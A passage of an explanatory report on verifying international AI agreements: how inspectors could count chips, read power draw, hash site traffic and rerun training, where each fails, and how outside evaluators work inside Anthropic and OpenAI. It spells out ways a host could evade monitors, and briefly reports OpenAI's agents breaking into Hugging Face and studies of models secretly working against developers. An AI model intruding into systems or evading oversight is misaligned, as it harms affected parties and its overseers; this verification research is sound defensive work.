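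| Argentina and Brazil | Yes | None fixed in advance | Large for both | All declared nuclear material | In place since 1991 |
| China's audit firms | Mostly on paper | Ban on share trading, which access averts | Continued access to American investors | Auditors' papers and staff | In place since 2022 |

Reciprocity may explain why Argentina and Brazil kept their promises of access, and why access held in the first years at Votkinsk. But Russia cited reciprocity when it gave up inspections that were equal on paper, arguing that it shouldn't admit Americans while its own inspectors couldn't travel. China's case also counts against this explanation. Its securities regulator says that the audit protocol binds both sides equally, but Chinese regulators have little reason to inspect American auditors, because hardly any American companies sell shares in China.

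The audit inspections are the best evidence that a penalty can make a host keep its promise of access. China had the same secrecy concerns in 2015 and 2022, but the penalty for refusing had grown from modest fines on a few accounting firms to an end to American trading in the shares of well over a hundred companies. The law also left American officials little room to back down.

Harsher penalties failed in Iraq and Iran. A penalty gives a host no reason to admit inspectors if the host expects to suffer it whether or not it cooperates. Iraq had been told that sanctions might continue even if it cooperated, and the United States had restored sanctions on Iran while Iran was complying. China, by contrast, could expect the trading ban to end once it admitted inspectors. Argentina and Brazil have continued to admit inspectors without any such threat.

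A host's interest in being believed explains the South American case better. Each government wanted to reassure its neighbour, and civilian leaders wanted control over nuclear programmes that their armed forces had started. Iraq is the hardest case for this explanation, because it had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and would have gained a great deal by proving it. However, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think he might still have some. Iran now has a reason for secrecy too, because a report telling inspectors where its enriched uranium is could also help someone bomb it.

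Hosts accept narrow inspections more easily, but narrowness alone doesn't make inspections last. Iran has kept its Bushehr power station open to inspectors, who can learn little about enrichment there. But it has refused visits to a small research reactor in Tehran that the June 2025 strikes didn't damage. North Korea expelled inspectors who were watching a single complex, and Russia stopped visits that revealed little about how its weapons worked. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, let inspectors account for all their nuclear material.

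The cases suggest that hosts are most likely to keep their promise of access while breaking it would still bring a penalty or lose them a benefit each year. China would put its companies' listings at risk by closing its audit firms to inspectors, and Argentina or Brazil would alarm its neighbour by ending inspections. In most of the withdrawals, the host had already lost the benefit or had stopped expecting it. France had a similar problem in Wuhan after it delivered the laboratory. However, the audit protocol is only four years old and has not yet been through a military crisis between the United States and China.

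### What remains after inspectors leave

Inspections leave a record of what the host had when inspectors last checked. When the bombing began in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of the isotope needed for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms may be enough for a first weapon, so the missing stock, if enriched further, could be enough for about ten. Because of the inspection record, negotiators know how much material Iran has to account for, even though inspectors can't say where it is.

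A baseline becomes less useful as the host makes or moves things. The IAEA's records of Iranian centrifuge production stop in February 2021, so they can't show how many machines Iran could use in a hidden plant. The last Russian figures under New START, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads. Analysts can count missile silos and bombers in satellite images, but they can't tell from them how many warheads Russia has since put on each missile.

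When a host withdraws access, other governments also learn that something may have changed. North Korea tested a bomb less than six weeks after it ended inspections in 2009. It gave almost no advance notice. More notice might have given other governments time to negotiate or prepare. Even without notice, they can take a specific breach, such as a broken seal or a refused visa, to the Security Council.

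Other governments can't tell what a host intends from its withdrawal of access. Tabnak notes that the IAEA's inability to account for Iran's uranium doesn't prove that Iran is building a weapon. Iraq's refusals badly misled other governments. When UNSCOM left, its records still listed chemical and biological material that Iraq said it had destroyed but couldn't document destroying. American and British leaders treated those gaps as evidence of hidden weapons in arguing for the 2003 invasion, but the Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles.

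## How could inspectors verify what happens at an AI training site?

With the tools available in 2026, inspectors could count the chips at a declared AI training site and make it hard for the host to remove any. They couldn't yet confirm what the chips compute unless the host let them read its code and data. Researchers have proposed several ways to confirm this without that access, and have tested a few on individual chips.

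### What an agreement would ask inspectors to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims:

- The host's declared computations took place as it described them.
- The models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test.
- The declared data centres ran nothing else.
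- The host has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rules.

A dishonest host would cheat on whichever of the four claims inspectors check least well, so strong evidence for the other three doesn't make up for weak evidence on that one. Workload verification, which checks that chips ran the computations their operator declared and no others, covers the first and third claims.

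Most proposed limits on AI training restrict the number of arithmetic operations. The draft US-China agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

A limit of 10²⁴ operations is low for a modern site. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours, and 100,000 chips could finish it in seven hours. Those chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the forbidden run would use only about 1 per cent of them. Inspectors would have to account for 99 per cent of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to check, because a single run would occupy the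 whole site for 29 days.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe an approach they call compute accounting. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The two sides then work out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough to violate the agreement.

### Plans, chips and cameras

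An inspection would start with the building's plans, as the IAEA's work at Rokkasho did. The plans show where the machine halls are, where data cables enter and how much power the site can draw, which limits the number of chips it can run. Inspectors could then walk round the site and look for differences from the plans. The host would have to reveal its layout and possibly some weak points in its security. None of this needs new technology, although a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack and colleagues lists better techniques for inspecting data-centre hardware among its research priorities.

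Next, inspectors would compare the chips with the host's list. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could start such inspections immediately. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction p of the chips are not what the host declared, and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the host has swapped 1 per cent of 100,000 chips for substitutes and moved the originals elsewhere. By checking 300 chips, inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding a substitute. A swap of this size matters because the 1,000 missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. If the host had swapped only 100 chips, the same check would have just a 26 per cent chance of finding one, but the missing chips would need more than nine months to complete the same run.

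The result depends on several assumptions. Inspectors must choose chips at random from a complete list and be able to recognise a substitute. The host must not learn which chips they chose in time to put the genuine ones back. Inspectors must also pick individual chips rather than whole racks. If the host had put all its substitutes in 14 of the site's roughly 1,400 racks, inspectors who opened four racks would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding one, even though four racks of 72 chips hold 288, almost the same sample size.

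After the count, inspectors could seal the racks and install cameras to check that the chips stay in place. The cameras would also record anyone connecting an unexpected cable, but the host would have to accept them filming its guards and equipment. Seals are less convenient here than in a nuclear store, because technicians regularly open racks to replace failed parts. Inspectors would need to record the serial number of each chip that arrived or left. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design.

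Inspectors can do some of this work without visiting the site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections as "relatively established", along with live video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It suggests that governments could try these methods when enforcing export controls, before they need them for an AI agreement. However, an auditor watching a video can't easily tell whether a rack contains working chips.

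Resident inspectors could respond to a broken seal within minutes, supervise repairs and maintain the instruments. The MIRI draft relies on this continuous access at first. The host would gather its chips into monitored facilities and face fewer inspections once automatic methods were ready. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

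Residents could also verify that chips are switched off, which is far easier than verifying what running chips compute. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors can't establish what some of the chips are doing, the host must turn them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the main reason monitored sites are controllable even with imperfect instruments. It would be expensive for a host that was obeying the rules, because it would lose the revenue from the idle chips.

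### Power readings

A power meter is useful because inspectors can own it and keep it physically separate from the host's computers. Training and everyday use also tend to draw power in different patterns. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports that during training, power rises briefly as the model processes a batch of data, varies over a longer period as the software works out how to adjust the weights, and drops whenever the system pauses to save a copy of the model. When a model answers users' requests, power rises and falls as batches of requests start and finish, without the large periodic drops.

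Software can recognise these patterns when the host isn't trying to disguise them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two studies. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by a chip and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families new to their software. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from the chips' own sensors. Both teams also tried to disguise training. The software still caught most of the attempts, but in the worst cases its detection rate fell below 50 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp restored their detection rate to at least 98 per cent with a second test.

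Power readings from a whole site are harder to interpret. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on five loads that resembled training but weren't. Each rule classified all five as training in at least 97 per cent of the traces. Two of the rules also missed one kind of real training in roughly half the traces. A site meter records only when the load rises and falls, so it can't distinguish two activities with the same timing.

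Inspectors also need to know how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on the work that a host could hide from a perfect power meter. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the numbers involved, the precision of the arithmetic and the chip's settings, all of which the host controls. If energy were the only constraint, the most the host could hide would be:

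hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] ÷ r_hidden

Here C is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy that each might plausibly have used. ΔE is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere from 100 to 130 units of energy, and the overheads are uncertain by 5 units. A host that did the declared work with 100 units could use another 35 for hidden work, and the total would still be consistent with its declaration. The hidden work must also fit into the chips' spare time, so the actual limit is the tighter of the two constraints.

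Kimpson and his co-authors measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a cautious upper limit, but they constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41 per cent. When they let inspectors rerun the declared work and imposed the strictest additional conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

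Even a 5.9 per cent margin is too loose to enforce the limit in the MIRI draft, because a site with 100,000 H100s could fit several forbidden runs a month into it. But it would be tight enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations on such a site for a month at a time.

Kimpson obtained much better results by asking a narrower question, whether a chip was doing only the kinds of work its operator had declared. Inspectors record the chip's current during each permitted kind of work. Software learns those patterns and raises an alarm when the current departs from them, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 chip. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within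 about three seconds.

The method depends heavily on the first recording. If inspectors leave out a permitted kind of work, the alarm goes off almost constantly when the chip does it, so they can at least see that something is wrong. But if the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may learn to treat training as normal and could then miss later training without raising any false alarms. Inspectors can guard against this by running some training themselves and checking that the alarm goes off, although Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

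The experiment also used a single chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had a detector with that error rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating, and it isn't known how well the method would work on combined readings.

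Power readings can also expose secrets. Kimpson and his co-authors cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions. A host would therefore want an information barrier between the detailed readings and the inspectors.

### Traffic in and out of the site

Forbidden training is of little use if its results can't leave the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a site's chips and the outside world, without letting inspectors read it.

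Their design relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a good hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The check would work as follows:

1. A gateway on every outside line copies the traffic, calculates its hashes and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The host keeps the traffic itself.
2. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the host sends the matching data to a secure facility.
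3. The facility recalculates the hashes. If they match, the host has produced the original data.
4. The facility checks whether the declared work really produced that data, and tells the inspectors the result.

The host has already committed to the hashes, so it can't invent a harmless explanation afterwards. Passive optical splitters let the host see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that no secrets are included. The gateway rewrites the routine labels on each data packet and evens out its timing, because a cheating host could otherwise hide a message in them. The two sides jointly generate the necessary random numbers, so neither has to trust a processor made by the other.

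The host could still run forbidden training inside the building, but the gateway would stop it from sending the resulting model out through the cables without leaving a record. Inspectors would still need guards or cameras to make sure nobody installs a radio link or carries out a storage drive. The host would have to store huge amounts of traffic for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have published only a design.

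Inspectors could also intercept the data that chips exchange during training and compare it with the declared work, as Baker and colleagues suggest. This would give better evidence of what happened inside the site, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chips, and the data includes the host's most valuable secrets.

A simpler option is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a trained model to answer questions mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. The method would suit a site whose operator had promised not to train large models at all, but not one whose operator was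 allowed to train some of them.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declared computation is to run it again on trusted machines and compare the results. Training suits this method because it is a long series of steps. The host saves the state of the model at intervals and records the data and code it used in between. To check one interval, inspectors load the saved state at its start, repeat the recorded steps and see whether they arrive at the next saved state.

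*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who want to check a commercial AI provider. This version divides training into blocks that a customer can check separately, so many machines can work on them at once. A hash confirms that the saved files are the ones the provider committed to earlier. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, so the customer accepts small discrepancies in the recalculated results. The tolerance must be loose enough to accept honest work but strict enough to catch false records.

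The sampling formula applies here too. If 0.1 per cent of the logged computations are false, inspectors who rerun 3,000 of them have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar example, in which 3,200 checks provide 96 per cent confidence. The number needed barely depends on the length of the log, so inspectors would rerun about 3,000 computations whether the host had logged a million or a billion.

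Rerunning the records need not take much computing. If each record covered one hour of work by one chip, 125 trusted chips could rerun 3,000 records in a day. Real training is harder to check this way because thousands of chips may work on the same step, and the trusted site must be able to hold the whole model.

Inspectors must choose the records at random, after the host has committed to the log. They must also weight the selection by the computing each record represents. Otherwise the host could hide a huge false computation in one record among thousands of small, accurate ones. Most importantly, the log must be complete, because rerunning records cannot reveal a training run that the host never logged. Inspectors need the chip count, power readings and network gateway mainly to detect such gaps.

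The reruns need a site where the host is willing to reveal its models and the inspectors will believe the results. The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, a neutral site that the parties would run together, would meet this need. The host would send in its encrypted data, the inspectors would send in their tests, and only the results would come out. The machines would have access to the host's model, but if the security held, nobody outside the host's staff would.

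Inspectors could also use a neutral data centre to check what the host had trained. Once the reruns have tied the final weights to a logged training run, inspectors can use the same machines to test the model for dangerous abilities. They can then compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the model the company deploys. A match shows that the company is using the tested model, but the tests themselves may be poor. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

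Governments have not yet built such a centre. Scher and Thiergart call the shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues still list a realistic plan for it as future work. The two sides would also have to agree on a location, and the host country could seize the machines if the agreement collapsed.

### Security features on the chips

Inspectors would need fewer outside instruments if the chips could produce trustworthy records of their own work. Some chips already have part of what this requires, an enclave, which is a protected part of the processor that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip can use these numbers to sign a statement of which software it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature without relying on a central authority.

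The signature confirms only that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. Inspectors must still examine that program and all the software beneath it, because a flaw in any of it could let the host falsify results or let the inspectors copy secrets. They must also trust the manufacturer, which could forge signatures if it kept copies of the secret numbers. This would be awkward between the United States and China, because each would have to rely on chips that the other might have influenced. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

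*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that enclaves slow a small language model by less than 7 per cent when it answers requests, and a larger one hardly at all. But manufacturers have achieved this speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers trust its guards, but it is a serious weakness in an arms control agreement, because the host has the chips in its own building and may have a government laboratory to help open them.

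A chip could also help inspectors verify its location. In one design Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send messages to the chip and time its signed replies. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A host might prefer this to a visit because it reveals only a rough location. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, however, another device could answer in its place.

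Chips that securely count their own operations would be more useful still, but they are much further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has such counters, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and they do little to stop an owner from falsifying the count. One proposal would add thousands of small security circuits, which would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip. Ansari rates secure counting as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

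### Staff and researchers

Interviews need no new equipment, and a forbidden project can be hard to hide from everyone who works on it. An engineer may know that a supposedly idle hall is running, or that colleagues have moved to a project nobody will discuss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use. They are unsure how effective the programmes would be, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The host's employees decide what information about it they reveal.

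Protection and rewards would make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum could matter more than money to someone who reports a government project, although the host government might see the offer as an invitation to defect.

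Staff are especially important if an agreement restricts research as well as training. Better methods can let a company train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit on operations becomes less effective over time. But research can require far fewer chips than training. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That is below the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored sites, so much of this research could continue without inspectors seeing the chips.

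Scher lists 28 possible measures against forbidden research, though he thinks some may prove undesirable. They include full-time auditors inside AI companies, much like the resident inspectors the American nuclear regulator has kept at the country's nuclear plants since 1978. Software could also review a company's code and show inspectors only suspected violations. A skilled researcher might fool an auditor who has little technical knowledge, but a highly qualified auditor could learn methods worth stealing. Companies might therefore object more strongly to auditors among their researchers than to inspectors counting chips.

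Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, few enough for governments to focus on. He expects this advantage to shrink as AI systems do more of the research, because inspectors can't interview an AI system's colleagues and its owner can easily copy it.

### Sites that the host didn't declare

Even if all of these checks work at a declared site, the host could train a forbidden model at an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detecting hidden sites the weakest part of the proposals they compared, because it gets harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

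By one estimate, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A site with 1,000 chips would need about a month, but it could fit in an ordinary building that satellites might never identify. Satellite monitoring is the easiest method for a host to accept because it exposes nothing that satellites can't already see. But images don't show what the chips are computing, and a host can put the chips in a building that already has heavy power use and cooling.

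Public information does not show where most advanced AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million of these chips. Epoch had located sites holding 15 per cent of them and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown buyers. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with spies and customs records could find many more. But if governments missed even 1 per cent of the world's chips, that would be about 200,000, far more than a forbidden run requires.

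Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for buildings. A few companies make most advanced chips, and only three make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared site. To find chips already sold, governments would have to compare sales records with inspectors' counts and demand access to suspicious buildings. Finding the last few thousand would probably depend on an informant.

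Several smaller sites might also train a model together. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors couldn't ignore a site just because it was too small to break the limit alone. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips is a response to this problem. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but a host that secretly linked 100 such groups could do it in under three weeks.

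### Three proposals compared

Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues and the MIRI group recommend many of the same tools but would use them differently.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agreement would do | Set rules for models, data and code that involve thousands of chips | Regulate computation in data centres, including secret government work | Stop training above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research |
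| How inspectors would check | Six layers: chip features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hashes from the host's data centre, followed by tests in a neutral one | Continuous access to chips gathered in monitored sites, with automatic methods added later |
| Main risk to the host | A flaw in a monitoring device or trusted site | A security failure at the neutral data centre | Foreigners close to its chips for long periods |
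| Readiness, by the proposal's own account | Staff-based layers fairly soon; devices after much more research | Not today, but probably after up to five years of serious effort | Technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025 |

Baker and colleagues want layers of verification that don't depend on one another, so that a host that had found a flaw in a chip's security could still be exposed by its staff or its power readings. They argue that each layer, once complete, could verify compliance by itself. The evidence so far doesn't support this for power readings, which, without reruns and secure hardware, leave too much room for hidden work. The layers may also be less independent than they seem, because a host that controls who enters the building can affect the network taps, sensors and interviews at once.

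The MIRI draft looks more ready partly because its inspectors would have an easier job. Because the agreement would ban nearly all large training, they wouldn't have to distinguish a safe training run from a dangerous one, and they could demand that the host turn off any chips they don't understand. Harack and colleagues want companies and armed forces to keep training while inspectors check compliance with detailed rules without learning secrets. This requires a neutral data centre and secure records, which the MIRI draft can do without at first. The MIRI group accepts that its inspections could leak sensitive information, and says that governments do not yet have the political will for its agreement. Its draft also depends on finding undeclared chips so that they can be moved to monitored sites.

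### Disagreements about readiness

The longest-standing disagreement is about devices that engineers could add to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might need only several months of focused effort to design, build and install new equipment beside the chips. Baker and colleagues see unsolved technical and security problems in the same kinds of equipment. Both could be right, because a few engineers might build a network tap in months, as Cankaya and colleagues expect to do with their gateway, and then need years to prove that it works at every large site against a government trying to defeat it.

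In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that with a serious effort, engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor, which sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, in under two years. Ansari still placed such designs in the research stage in April 2026. This doesn't refute the estimate, since it depended on a serious effort, but it shows that progress wasn't automatic. Ansari also thinks the methods most useful for a treaty are the least mature. He worries that chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries before the methods are ready.

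Ansari argues for a less demanding standard too. Nuclear inspectors use seals that reveal tampering rather than prevent it. AI inspectors could do the same, as long as they could investigate quickly and the agreement treated an unexplained broken seal as serious. This standard would suit a chip count, which inspectors can repeat, but it wouldn't protect a host against the theft of its model weights.

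Experiments so far have tested only separate parts of these systems. Researchers have measured power and current on real chips, including some deliberate attempts at disguise, and enclaves are already in commercial use. The outside gateway is still a design, and the neutral data centre doesn't yet have a detailed plan. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects in which one team tries to defeat another's safeguards. Two friendly governments could run one at a single data centre, much as Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a warhead. They could measure how many false alarms a real site produces and how many reruns fail for innocent reasons. Negotiators would need both figures to decide what counts as a violation.

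## Which outsiders can enter AI training sites today?

At the end of 2026, outside researchers are working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI companies, and the European Commission can demand access to their models. None of these arrangements is known to let anyone into the buildings that house the chips. American officials can visit some data centres abroad that use American chips, but only if the host government allows it.

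An outsider with a desk and a laptop at an AI company can read internal documents and question staff. An outsider with access to a model can test what it does, usually over the internet and from any country. Someone inside the data centre can count chips but learns little about the model. Having one kind of access doesn't give an outsider the others. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so a researcher based at Anthropic would need Amazon's or Google's permission to see those chips.

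### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had started receiving this access.

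METR's team at Anthropic has six members. They have company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. The researchers can therefore pick up information informally, as resident scientists do, but they are also there to evaluate Anthropic and will publish their findings.

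Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require METR to delete certain narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly dispute a deletion as long as it doesn't reveal the deleted material. These terms came after hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

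Accounts differ on what METR may see. The NDTV version of the Reuters report says that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also from Reuters, and UA.News list the same subjects as things Anthropic may delete from a published assessment. If METR can read architecture details but not publish them, it could still base a conclusion on them. Otherwise, it has to rely on what Anthropic says about them.

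Anthropic's explanation suggests that evaluators will see a good deal of information that the company doesn't publish. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't release to the public, and says it is giving evaluators deep access so that they can report conclusions instead. An evaluator who could read the schedule of training runs would be better able to notice an undeclared run than someone counting chips. However, METR's role is to assess risk, and nobody has asked it to certify how the company used its chips.

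UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but federal examiners have statutory powers, so an American bank can't remove them for reaching conclusions it dislikes. METR is at Anthropic by the company's consent, and no law requires Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

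METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to deletions that they may dispute.

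Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting company based in Dublin, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The work covers evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, and checking that they behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. It also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture doesn't clearly meet that standard, because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to help companies adopt Anthropic's models.

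### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too. OpenAI was under pressure to open up because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

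Later that month, OpenAI published the four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company had misjudged a risk, because attackers couldn't use that finding.

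OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and probably the systems that monitor models | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
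| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors will get much more time than the Hugging Face investigators did. Those three researchers could have spent at most 18 working days on site between them. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which comes to about 520 working days between them if they all work there full time.

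Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

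OpenAI can also ask Transluce to delete intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, including whatever Transluce learns about unreleased models. The public won't see that version, even though a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

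Apollo has somewhat different restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to delete confidential evidence but can't object just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and considers the four assessors good choices, but argues that the agreements plainly fall short of Altman's promise.

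In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule weakens one of the best reasons for placing someone inside a company, which is that employees may confide in them. The technician who told David Kelly about smallpox at the Vector institute would probably have kept quiet if Kelly had been required to tell the managers first.

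OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These are fair points about a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. But OpenAI made its September promise before negotiating any terms, and retreated from it within ten weeks. Mother Jones, one of the programme's harshest critics, also has an interest to declare, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

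Goodfire is the least like an inspector. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire might still find a serious problem, but its main job is to help OpenAI fix problems.

Both companies also connect their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't give METR or anyone else a right that a court would enforce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a sentence saying that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the accord. The article treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but the quoted sentence doesn't say that.

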